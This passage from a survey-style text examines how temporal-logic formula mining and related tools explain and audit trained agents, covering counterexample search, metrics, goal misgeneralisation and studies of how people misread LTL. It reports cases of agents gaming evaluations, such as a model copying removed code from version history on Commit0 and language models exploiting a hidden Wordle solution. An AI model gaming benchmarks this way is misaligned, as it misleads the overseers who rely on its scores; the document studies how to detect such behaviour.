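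One network had learned from examples of the rule G(a → X b), meaning that b immediately follows every a. It classified all the sequences in its test set correctly. LEXR nevertheless found a sequence of 34 letters that the network accepted even though c follows one of its a's. The final formula was

G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)).

This formula is hard to read, but with one letter per step it is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), which means that every a is followed by b, either on the next step or after an unbroken run of c's. In the counterexample, the a that breaks the intended rule is followed by c and then b. The formula therefore describes a looser rule than the trainers intended, and the results on the test set had not revealed this.

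LEXR can also restrict an explanation to part of the input, such as sequences that contain a c, but this didn't always help. For a network trained on F(a ∧ X b), LEXR timed out after 400 seconds under that restriction, and the last formulas it proposed were correct for only 57% of test sequences on average. For a network that recognises balanced brackets, LEXR reached 100% accuracy on nine of twelve such restrictions and timed out on the other three, where accuracy averaged 54%. No LTL formula can describe brackets nested to unlimited depth, so the search can't capture some behaviour however many counterexamples it receives.

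### Choosing tests that tell rival formulas apart

Random tests are inefficient if the situations that matter are rare. Roy and Huang measured this by stopping some of their own searches early, so that they produced wrong formulas, and testing those formulas on random traces. When any sequence of events was possible, 60 traces exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In four simulated environments, where an agent acting at random produced the traces, 300 traces exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas. The other 114 were wrong about at most 0.2% of random traces. A formula that is wrong about 0.2% of traces passes 300 random tests more than half the time.

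Their remedy is to construct the test traces. The learner keeps every formula up to a size limit that agrees with the traces labelled so far. It then searches for a trace on which its current best formula and a rival disagree. In an environment, the search follows only the moves that are possible there. A teacher labels the trace, which rules out at least one of the two formulas. If the search proves that no such trace exists, the rival is equivalent and the learner discards it without asking the teacher.

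In one example, a service robot should deliver each object before it picks up another. The current formula requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, and the rival formula also forbids a second pickup before that delivery. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the current formula but violates the rival. The teacher rejects the trace, so the rival replaces the current formula.

With this procedure, the learner found a correct formula in all 180 runs, from up to five million candidates. Beyond the initial ten traces, it used an average of 6.2 questions when any sequence was possible and 2.5 in the environments. That was only two to four more questions than the shortened searches had used in the same environments, and far fewer than the 300 random tests that missed most of the errors. The teacher was a program that never made a mistake, the learner knew the target's size to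 within one, and the environments had at most 154 states.

For a trained agent, the "teacher" would have to be the agent itself, which produces runs but can't label a trace on request. The analyst therefore has to turn the distinguishing trace into a situation and see what the agent does there. The two shortest formulas for the parcel robot, ¬o ∧ G¬w and X(¬w U o), disagree about the trace [∅, o, w, ∅], so the analyst can test them by putting a puddle just beyond the office. If the robot drives into the puddle, the first formula is false of that run. Staying dry is some evidence for the first formula, but the test may need many repetitions if the agent acts partly at random.

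Wrong expectations about the formula can lead the learner to miss the right one. Roy and Huang let the teacher give hints, such as that the requirement concerns the order of events. Wrong hints did no harm when they only changed the order in which the learner considered formulas. When wrong hints restricted the candidates, the learner found the right formula in only 74 of 100 runs with arbitrary sequences and 43 of 80 in environments. This was because the search widened only if no formula in the restricted set fitted, and often a wrong one did. An analyst who searches only for the kind of rule the agent was supposed to learn risks the same error.

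### Changing the starting conditions

Some formulas can't be told apart in the environment where the agent trained. In Roy and Huang's taxi game, F(deliver) and F(pick up ∧ F deliver) agree on every possible run, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. If the game could start with the passenger already in the taxi, a run that delivers the passenger without a pickup would satisfy the first formula and violate the second.

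A perfect score on fresh runs therefore carries over only partly to new conditions. If no kind of run becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the violation rate can grow by at most a factor of k, so a bound of 0.6% becomes 6% for k = 10. Suppose the shortest route is flooded in 0.5% of test runs and the robot always drives through the water. A sample of 500 runs has about an 8% chance (0.995^500) of containing no flood, in which case G¬w passes. If a leaking pipe then floods the route on half of all days, the robot violates G¬w in half its runs, a hundred times the old rate. If the new conditions include a situation that could not occur in testing, no finite k exists and this argument gives no bound on the violation rate.

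An overall satisfaction rate doesn't show which runs fail, so the analyst can test each important condition separately. Establishing the 0.6% bound for each of 20 starting points takes 500 runs from each, or 10,000 in total. Simulation makes this feasible for a grid game, but usually not for a physical robot.

The policy comparison by Yuasa and colleagues partly addresses this, because it samples states that the agent may not have visited in any recorded run. But two policies can agree on randomly chosen states and still disagree on the few that determine whether the robot gets wet.

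### What the published metrics measure

With TLNet, Yuasa and colleagues introduced three numerical measures of how good an explanation is: conciseness, consistency and strictness. These depend only on the text of the formulas, so a short, repeatable formula could score well on all three and still be false. Classification accuracy is therefore needed to detect false formulas.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record which action the agent takes in each state and search for the shortest set of logical rules that reproduces these choices. The rules link a situation to an action at the same step and contain no temporal operators. According to the learned rules, a simulated car at a crossroads sets its speed mainly by its distance from crossing vehicles and accelerates only if none is in the way.

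Their main metric, the *activation rate*, shows how well the rules account for each action:

activation rate = (steps at which the agent takes the action and the rules imply it) / (steps at which the agent takes the action).

Suppose the car brakes at 100 of 1,000 steps, and the rule is "brake if another vehicle is close". If a vehicle is close at 90 of those 100 steps, the activation rate is 0.9. The rate leaves out steps at which the rule implies braking but the car does something else. If a vehicle is also close at 200 other steps, the rule is right only 90 times out of 290, but the activation rate is still 0.9. A rule that always implies braking would score 1. The rule search partly guards against this, because its examples also list the actions the agent did not take. But on new runs, an analyst should report both the activation rate and how often the car brakes when the rule implies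 braking.

Calculating accuracy separately for each action is still useful. If the agent makes an emergency stop at 5% of steps, rules that never predict one could be 95% accurate overall.

Veronese and colleagues also measure how much each feature of the situation contributes to the rules, and how far two sets of rules differ in wording and in meaning. They use these distances to track changes in an agent's strategy during training, which can occur while its reward stays the same. For temporal formulas, Roy and Huang measure distance in meaning as the share of test traces on which two formulas disagree. On the four original parcel traces, the distance between ¬o ∧ G¬w and F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w is zero. Adding the run of a robot that reaches the office without a parcel, [∅, ∅, ∅, o], raises it to 1/5. Like specificity, this distance depends on which traces the analyst includes.

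| Measure | What it requires | Which test it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | fresh runs | truth; also stability, if the starting conditions vary |
| Classification accuracy | fresh runs of the agent and its rivals | truth and specificity |
| Activation rate | the agent's action at each step | coverage of each action |
| Divergence from a newly trained policy | the agent's action probabilities and a simulator | coverage, partly specificity and stability |
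| Conciseness, consistency, strictness | only the formulas | none directly |

### Does a formula only redescribe the data?

Any two disjoint finite sets of traces have a separating formula, so a sceptic can object that a mined formula is just a compressed copy of the recordings. Veronese and colleagues make the related complaint that policy summaries based on a limited set of trajectories typically come with no formal way to check how well they match the agent's decisions or apply to new situations.

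The objection is correct for the patchwork (¬o ∧ X X ¬w) ∨ p, but it is too strong for a short formula, because there are few short formulas and most of them do not fit. For the 7.9 million formulas of size 8 in the parcel robot's vocabulary, the corrected bound gives

ln(7,900,000/0.05)/500 ≈ 3.8%.

With 95% confidence, every formula of size 8 that is true of all 500 recorded runs has a violation rate below 3.8%, even though the search used those same runs. The bound does not cover the patchwork, because its size grows with the sample. The bound also covers only whether a formula is true, not how informative it is, and the vaguest formulas of size 8 satisfy it most easily.

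Correctly predicting fresh runs is stronger evidence for a formula if the prediction could easily have failed. F o would hold in 500 new runs of almost any robot that can find the office. F(p ∧ F o) is easier to fail because the robot must also deliver the parcel. If a random robot delivers the parcel in 1 run out of 100, its chance of doing so five times in a row is one in ten billion.

Predictions about changed conditions are the most likely to be wrong, but they are informative even when they fail. If the robot drives through the flooded route, G¬w is false, and the analyst has learned something about the robot that the original traces did not show.

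## Can mined formulas reveal a strategy nobody intended?

An unintended strategy is behaviour that scores well in training but is not what the designer wanted. A faulty reward can cause it. For example, if the parcel robot is rewarded whenever something heavy rests on a pressure mat at the office, it may learn to park on the mat and never collect a parcel. An unintended strategy can also arise under a correct reward, if nothing in training distinguishes the intended goal from an easier substitute. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation the agent still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal, and the resulting drop in reward is a warning sign. This warning is absent when the reward is faulty, because the wrong behaviour continues to earn reward.

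An analyst can look for unintended strategies by comparing the agent with another agent, mining the runs that succeeded in an odd way, or searching for formulas that contradict the designer's expectations.

### Comparing the agent with another agent

A formula that separates a trained agent from a random one mostly describes competence, which the designer wanted anyway. A second competent agent, or an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training), is a better reference because it shares most of the trained agent's ordinary skills. Roy and colleagues used PriTL to compare trained policies in this way and found formulas that revealed which Frozen Lake policies ignore holes. But they had trained both groups of policies themselves and knew the difference in advance.

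The clearest discovery made by comparing agents came from a method that does not use temporal logic. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of language-model agents by their individual actions. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose in two lines, leaving out task-specific details. A program places similar summaries close together on a map, then highlights regions where one group's actions are denser than the other groups'. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted region and decides whether they are suspicious.

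On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from software libraries, the map highlighted a cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The model was copying the missing code from the project's version history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have gone from eight solved tasks to three, while the others lost two each, which could partly be chance.

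This loophole was not hard to find by reading the logs. A reviewer who picked MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found the copying after about 6 actions, or after 1 with Hodoscope. Hodoscope saved more work on two benchmarks with known exploits, where it reduced the number of actions to read from 91 to 4 and from 29 to 3. But reading the actions isn't always enough. When Zhong and colleagues showed a language model one such look at the version history, the model labeled the action routine until they gave it a report describing the exploit.

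The comparison can't reveal a habit that both groups share, so the choice of reference matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. They trained 96 of them on a first object and then on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. In LTL, reaching object a before object b is ¬b U a (if the agent can't reach both at once), so the runs for each pair give a satisfaction rate for that formula. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. A comparison with the checkpoint saved between the stages could miss such a preference, since both agents have it. An agent trained only on the second object would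 be a better reference.

Hodoscope also ignores the order of actions. Reading the version history may be cheating if an agent does it before submitting its work, but harmless afterwards. A miner could distinguish the two cases with the formula F(h ∧ F s), where h means that the agent reads the history and s means that it submits, but only after somebody has defined h.

### Successes that look wrong

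Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs in which an agent correctly answers the same question about a codebase, once after retrieving the relevant code and once without retrieving anything. A test of the final answer gives both runs full marks. To describe the run without retrieval, a miner should compare it with ordinary successful runs. If it used failed runs for comparison, it could return a formula that only describes success.

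The analyst first needs a way to pick out odd runs. Speed is one clue, since MiniMax-M2.5's running time on Commit0 rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy. Broken rules are another clue. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 359 runs of customer-service agents in a simulated shop against five temporal rules, one of which requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. In five of those 21, the shop's software rejected none of the agent's actions, so it did not fully enforce the shop's policy.

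People wrote those rules after inspecting failed runs, so this was checking rather than mining. A miner could use the 21 runs as positive examples, but many irrelevant formulas would also fit so few runs. *Insights Generator (2026)*, a system in which language-model agents test hypotheses about large sets of traces, includes instructions not to generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20 traces and to reserve high confidence for more than 100.

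### Formulas that contradict expectations

In *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018) search for formulas that would surprise the user. The user supplies a *prior*, a probability distribution over runs that represents what they already believe. Xu and colleagues score each formula as in the StarCraft II study, but replace the random agent's rate with the prior probability that a run satisfies the formula, and divide the score by the length of a run. They call the result the *information gain* and maximise it among formulas that are short enough and true of a large enough share of the runs.

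The replacement can reverse a ranking. Suppose the parcel robot delivers in 99% of its runs and enters the canteen in 60%, for no obvious reason. The scores below omit the division by length.

| Behaviour | Robot | Random agent | Designer expects | Score against random agent | Score against expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivers the parcel | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.50 | 0.02 |
| enters the canteen | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.14 |

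The random agent makes delivery stand out, whereas the designer's expectations make the detour stand out.

In their first case study, Xu and colleagues simulated 100 runs of a number between 1 and 10 that falls by one, stays the same or rises by one with equal probability (except at the ends of the range). They planted two patterns. In 60 runs the number had to reach 1 or 2 within the first five steps and be 9 or 10 at steps 51 and 52. In 60 runs, 20 of them the same as before, it had to reach 1 or 2 between steps 71 and 80. Using the unmodified process as the prior, the search returned

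(G[51,52](x ≥ 9) ∧ F[0,5](x ≤ 2)) ∨ F[71,80](x ≤ 2),

which recovers both patterns.

The second case study shows how much the result depends on the prior. The number now fell with probability 0.6 and rose with probability 0.2. For a user who expected it to fall and rise equally often, the number was surprisingly low, and every condition in the mined formula had the form "x is at most …". For a user who expected it to fall with probability 0.9, it was surprisingly high, and every condition had the form "x is at least …".

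The third used the closest thing to a trained policy, a robber with a computed policy in a game of cops and robbers. The robber wants to reach one of three banks while making the cop believe it is heading for another. From 192 runs, the search found that the robber eventually enters a certain region and stays there for at least 30 steps. Further formulas linked the robber's movements to the cop's belief. For example, in 99.5% of runs, whenever the robber was in the region and the cop expected it at bank 3, the robber was in one particular block within two steps.

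Some candidate rules scored well although their conditions almost never held. Xu and colleagues therefore added the share of steps at which a rule's condition holds to its score. For the cop's belief in bank 2, this change replaced a rule whose condition held at 1% of steps (information gain 0.325) with one whose condition held at 98% (0.322).

The surprise in this case is so large partly because the prior placed the robber in a random block at every step, independently of where it had just been, which gave the bank 3 rule a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A robber that can't jump across the map will tend to stay near where it was, whatever its strategy. *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning (2019)* avoids this problem by defining its prior only over runs that the environment can produce. The robber's policy also came from earlier work on deception, so its strategy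 was already known. The formulas describe where the robber goes but don't reveal that it is trying to mislead anyone.

### The coin at the end of the level

None of these searches can distinguish two events that always occur together. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end.

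Let c mean that the agent touches the coin and e that it is at the end of the level. The formulas F c and F e are true of the same training runs and have the same size, so there is no basis for mining one rather than the other. Adding runs or changing the reference agent doesn't help, because the two formulas have the same truth value on every run of these levels, whichever agent is playing.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The formula F e ∧ G¬c, meaning that the agent reaches the end and never touches the coin, describes these runs and is false of every successful training run.

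Even in the new levels, a satisfaction rate can mislead. *CoinRun (2023)*, a follow-up study, reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That rate alone doesn't show that the agent partly learned to seek the coin, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels, as the coin often lies in the agent's path. With these two rates, F c scores only 0.003 nats. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

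Missing the coin also doesn't by itself show that an agent has the wrong goal, since a lost agent would miss it too. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the run to be more probable under a policy that pursues some goal than under an arbitrary one. They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world, reported here as negative logs, so lower values mean more probable runs. A run to the goal's old position scored 14.1 under goal-directed policies and 30 under arbitrary ones, so it counted as goal-directed. A run in which the policy got stuck did not count, because it scored 72 under goal-directed policies and 69 under arbitrary ones.

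Separating the coin from the end of the level doesn't show whether the agent learned to run right or to run to the wall that marks the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "run right". They had to think of both explanations before they could design this test.

Their game of keys and chests has an unintended strategy that depends on the order of events. The agent uses up one key to open each chest and earns a reward for each one it opens. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In new runs with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This habit can be written as ¬l U k, where k means that the agent has collected every key and l means that it opens the last chest. A miner could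 find this formula in the new runs, but in the training runs collecting every key looks like good play.

Training on a few levels that separate the goals can prevent the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* reports that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* proves that if levels that separate the goals are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal on average. It instead trains agents to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the best possible reward, which focuses training on the levels where the wrong goal does badly. This reduced misgeneralisation but did not always eliminate it. Levels that separate the goals would also help an analyst, because they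 produce runs on which only one of F c and F e holds.

General rules about what agents learn are a poor substitute for such tests. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young, however, found that shape usually mattered more.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent (2026)* avoids the problem by training a policy that is itself a small decision tree. In its test environment, the goal is always in the same corner during training. Unlike traces, which show only what the agent did, the tree shows which inputs the policy uses, so a reader can detect the misgeneralisation without moving the goal.

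### Events without a proposition

A formula can only include events for which someone has defined a proposition. If the only proposition in the CoinRun vocabulary were "the level is complete", moving the coin would produce no formula showing that the agent ignores it. The vocabulary for the StarCraft II agent that stopped at secondary targets came from an expert's rules and may have the same limitation. Unintended strategies are especially likely to involve events without propositions, because designers define propositions for what they expect to matter.

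One remedy is to generate propositions by rule. *LogicGuard* does this for household tasks, with a proposition for each object the robot holds, each state of an object and each action on an object. People still define the propositions for the goal. A house with 100 objects and ten states for each would have 1,000 propositions for object states alone. With 51 propositions, there are 102² = 10,404 formulas of the form F(a ∧ F b), where a and b are literals. With 1,000 there are 4 million, so the search takes almost 400 times as long. The statistical guarantee weakens much less, with the earlier upper bound on the violation rate for 500 runs rising from 2.4% to 3.6%. A person also has to read through many more irrelevant formulas.

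Kouteili and colleagues reduce the need for propositions by mining formulas that compare and update numbers in the record, such as a player's coordinates. The record must still contain the relevant quantity. Their miner infers what each action does, so the actions don't need labels. From 12 winning and 12 losing traces, it learned to reach the goal and avoid the holes in every FrozenLake layout they tested.

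A language model can also propose the vocabulary. In *ExoPredicator (2025)*, a system for robot planning, a model takes a recorded run and the robot's goal and suggests a small set of essential propositions. A program then keeps those that help a planner reproduce successful demonstrations efficiently. This filter is sensible for planning but poor for finding unintended behaviour, because it would probably discard an event like the detour through the canteen.

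Neural networks can learn events from raw observations, but what they learn depends on the training signal. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a network to predict an agent's rewards from images by learning symbols and an automaton that reads them. They give it the correct number of symbols, five, and acknowledge that this number is often unknown in practice. On the original CoinRun levels, training would not push such a network to learn separate symbols for the coin and the end of the level, because either one predicts the reward.

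Huang and colleagues' system learns 16 or 32 types of event from whether each run eventually failed. If the benchmark counts cheating as success, the system may assign cheating and honest work to the same type. The types also have no preset meaning, so a person has to work out what each one means from the logged steps. Using discrete event types lowered the network's score for predicting failures by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points on a standard measure. An automaton built from the events kept about 91% of the network's score.

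Hodoscope needs no vocabulary in advance because a person names the behaviour after seeing the cluster. Without the summaries, though, a reviewer had to read 31 actions instead of 3 to find the known exploit on one benchmark. Once a person has named a behaviour, they can define a proposition for it and mine the traces again for what comes before and after it.

### Discoveries and recoveries

No published study appears to have used a mined temporal formula to discover an unintended strategy in a trained agent that the researchers did not already know about. The closest results differ from this in what the researchers knew beforehand and in their method.

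| Study | Result | Known beforehand? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | patterns in simulated numbers; a deceptive robber's movements | yes | mined formulas |
| Roy and colleagues | policies that ignore holes | yes | mined formulas |
| Ghosh and Neider | a network accepts a looser rule than intended | apparently not | mined formulas, but for a sequence classifier |
| Langosco and colleagues | agent runs past the coin | suspected, and tested on purpose | changed environment |
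| Huang and colleagues | successful runs that break shop policy unhindered | apparently not | hand-written formulas |
| Zhong and colleagues | copying from version history on Commit0 | no | comparison of single actions |
| Zhong and colleagues | exploits on two other benchmarks | yes | comparison of single actions |

Ghosh and Neider's result comes closest, but their program could query the network on any sequence, which is rarely possible with an agent in an environment.

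Planted exploits allow a fairer test of miners, as long as the person choosing the vocabulary doesn't know what they are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments (2026)* builds games with hidden exploits that a program can detect. In one experiment, language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models found and used it, often only after several games, and then almost always used it again. If each game is one step and h means that the model used the hidden solution, this habit is roughly G(h → G h). A miner given h would probably find the formula easily. The harder test is to withhold h and see whether the analyst comes up with it from the raw logs.

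## Do people understand the formulas correctly?

Researchers mine temporal logic formulas partly because they expect people to be able to read them. Raha and colleagues, who built Scarlet, describe LTL formulas as "typically easy to interpret by human users". *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences, and none had tested its formulas on anyone except the authors. Measures such as conciseness can't replace testing the formulas on other people.

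### Does the rule guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues then ran a test of their own with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a starting position in a grid version of capture-the-flag and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's movements. Blue had to reach the flag and carry it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

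- Every plan that satisfies the formula wins, so the formula is valid.
- No plan can satisfy the formula.
- Some plan satisfies the formula and loses.

The formulas appeared as STL symbols, as indented text with every symbol translated into English, or as a decision tree. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, better than the average participant, because half of the formulas in the pool were valid.

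Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Errors rose slightly with complexity, but not significantly. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the result doesn't show that a formula as short as F(p ∧ F o) ∧ G¬w would be equally hard.

Participants tended to approve formulas, so they were more often right than wrong about valid formulas and more often wrong than right about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they had found one. For example, suppose an engineer wants to know whether the parcel robot's rule, F p ∧ F o ∧ G¬w, guarantees a delivery. The engineer thinks of the run [p, o], in which the robot picks up the parcel and takes it to the office. But [o, p] also satisfies the rule,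 and in that run the parcel never reaches the office. An engineer who stops at the first good example will tend to approve rules that allow failures.

Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is too little to tell which of their answers to trust.

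### Practice with examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements by having them construct examples. In their game, the blue agent wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The 55 participants decided whether each of ten formulas guaranteed a win, so random guessing would score 50%.

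A control group answered without drawing paths. Two other groups first had to draw paths on the map. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the formula to answer "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the formula.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
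| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people per group after exclusions, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A 95% interval around the five-point gain runs from roughly −6 to +16 points. Still, a reviewer who is right two times out of three is of little use for approving a robot. The bias towards approval did not reappear, as accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid formulas.

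Of the paths drawn without feedback, 34% broke the formula. Some were one step off, and others ignored whole parts of it. In the feedback group, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%. Drawing correct paths did not reliably lead to correct answers. When a formula was invalid, the paths drawn obeyed it more often for wrong answers than for right ones. This makes sense, because three winning paths don't prove that every path wins. The result also means that some participants correctly answered "invalid" because they had drawn a losing path that the formula did not allow. One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the formula would stop it.

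Hurley and colleagues wrote all their formulas using grid coordinates, because the task would otherwise have been trivial. A formula such as "Eventually at the goal, and always more than two squares from any opponent" obviously guarantees safety. Mined formulas often use propositions like these, as in TLNet's "eventually at goal; always away from chaser", so people may do better with them than the 65% average suggests.

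### Common misreadings of the operators

Judging a guarantee requires reasoning about every run that a formula allows. Recognising what the formula means is easier, but even trained readers make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study these mistakes after a speaker at a robotics talk made an error while introducing LTL and the audience didn't notice. They surveyed three classes of students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had worked with LTL. In the main surveys, students made errors in 23% to 24% of their translations from short formulas into English, and researchers in 15%. For translations from English into LTL, the rates were 47% and 28% respectively.

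The table applies four of the errors they catalogued to the parcel robot, with m for "the motor is running".

| Formula | Trace | Correct verdict | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬o U p | [∅, ∅, ∅] | false | p need never happen |
| m U o | [m, m, {m, o}] | true | m must stop when o begins |
| p → X o | [∅, p, ∅] | true | the rule applies at every step |
| F(p ∧ X G¬p) | [p, ∅, p, ∅] | true | the rule applies to the first p |

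In the first row, as with the coding agent's rule ¬d U t, readers can easily forget that "until" requires the second event to happen. Half of the 57 students in one class made this error when translating formulas, as did nine of the 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud in interviews. In the second row, the formula is true even though the motor is still running when the robot reaches the office, because the formula requires the motor to run before that step and doesn't restrict it from then on. The English sentence "the motor runs until the robot reaches the office" usually implies that the motor then stops.

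The third formula applies only to the first step of the trace, where the robot picks up nothing, but readers often add an "always" that isn't there. The fourth formula is a common attempt to write "the robot picks up a parcel exactly once". It is also true of a robot that picks up two parcels, because no pickup follows the second one. The condition-action template from the StarCraft II study has the same form. A reader may take "Banshees present, then they target the command centre" to describe the first time Banshees appear, but the formula is true if this happens at any point in the game.

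Finite traces cause further errors. On an infinite trace, G X p means that p is true at every step from the second on. With the strong next, it is false on every finite trace, because X p fails at the last step. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found many errors about the length of traces. Respondents recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics still got 8% of answers wrong when matching a formula with a trace, 20% when describing a formula in English and 34% when writing a formula. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, used the catalogue of errors to build a tutoring program that adapts to each learner.

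Most of these error rates are well below the 55% in Siu and colleagues' game, though the students' 47% for writing formulas comes close. The comparison is rough, because most people surveyed had studied the logic and the questions were different. An older study that Siu and colleagues cite compares tasks within one group, students learning a specification language called Z. They did worse the more they had to reason about consequences, answering correctly 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations whose definitions were incomplete.

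### Asking questions and watching clips

People can also use temporal logic to question an agent without reading any formulas. In the system that Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built for this purpose, a user chooses from menus how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. A program turns the choices into an LTL formula, searches a library of the agent's recorded runs and plays the matching clips. For example, a user may ask for clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1 behind another car, is at some point no longer behind a car, and ends in lane 4. The formula is

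(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4.

On a finite trace, F G lane 4 just means that the car is in lane 4 at the last step, though the user never has to know this.

Amitai and colleagues first tested the system on 40 people recruited online, two of whom they excluded for finishing unusually fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in which they matched clips with queries or queries with English descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly, and on all six they did better than chance. About 90% of the wrong answers came from either confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on what happens during the clip. The second mistake concerns the temporal part of the query, so even a simple menu did not remove the difficulty entirely.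 Amitai and colleagues themselves make a mistake in their introduction to the logic, where they state that a trace satisfies "always in lane 1" although the car leaves the lane at the last step.

In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault that the researchers had planted. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that the HIGHLIGHTS program had selected as important. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. If the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur by chance about a third of the time.

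How the students worked is more informative. After watching two clips of the fault, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the correct trigger among their guesses, but three of them later abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. ASQ-IT users started with worse guesses, but six of the eight revised them, and four of those six improved their score. One student suspected that the trigger was being above a car in lane 2, then searched for clips of the car above others in different lanes to rule out a broader explanation.

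The students still had to think of the right question. Mining could suggest questions, for example by proposing a formula and showing clips that satisfy it and clips that violate it. Siu and colleagues also recommend presenting formulas with example runs. Hurley and colleagues suggest choosing runs with robustness close to zero, which only just satisfy the formula and so may reveal unwanted behavior that it permits. Neither group has tested its suggestion.

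### Leaving the checking to a program

A program can use a formula without anyone reading it. The program in Hurley and colleagues' feedback group caught every path that broke the formula, including those whose writers thought they had obeyed it. A program can also check whether F p ∧ F o ∧ G¬w guarantees a delivery by searching for a trace that satisfies the rule but violates F(p ∧ F o). It soon finds [o, p], which a person can understand more easily than the formula. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that a program could also have answered the questions in their game. They used winning as a stand-in for goals that people find hard to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. For such goals, a person still has to judge whether the rule is good enough.

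People also have to interpret the results. A monitor that uses the short formula ¬o ∧ G¬w would never raise an alarm about a missing parcel, and its owner has to understand the formula to know this. When a monitor does raise an alarm, it reports only "false", without a reason. In *Computer Says No*, Wickström (2025) describes this problem with Quickstrom, a tool that tests web applications against temporal formulas. After a failed test, a developer has to compare the formula with the trace by eye, so Wickström argues for error messages that explain the failure. For people who write STL, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that generates example signals for a formula. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, used it to correct their own definitions of dangerous traffic situations.

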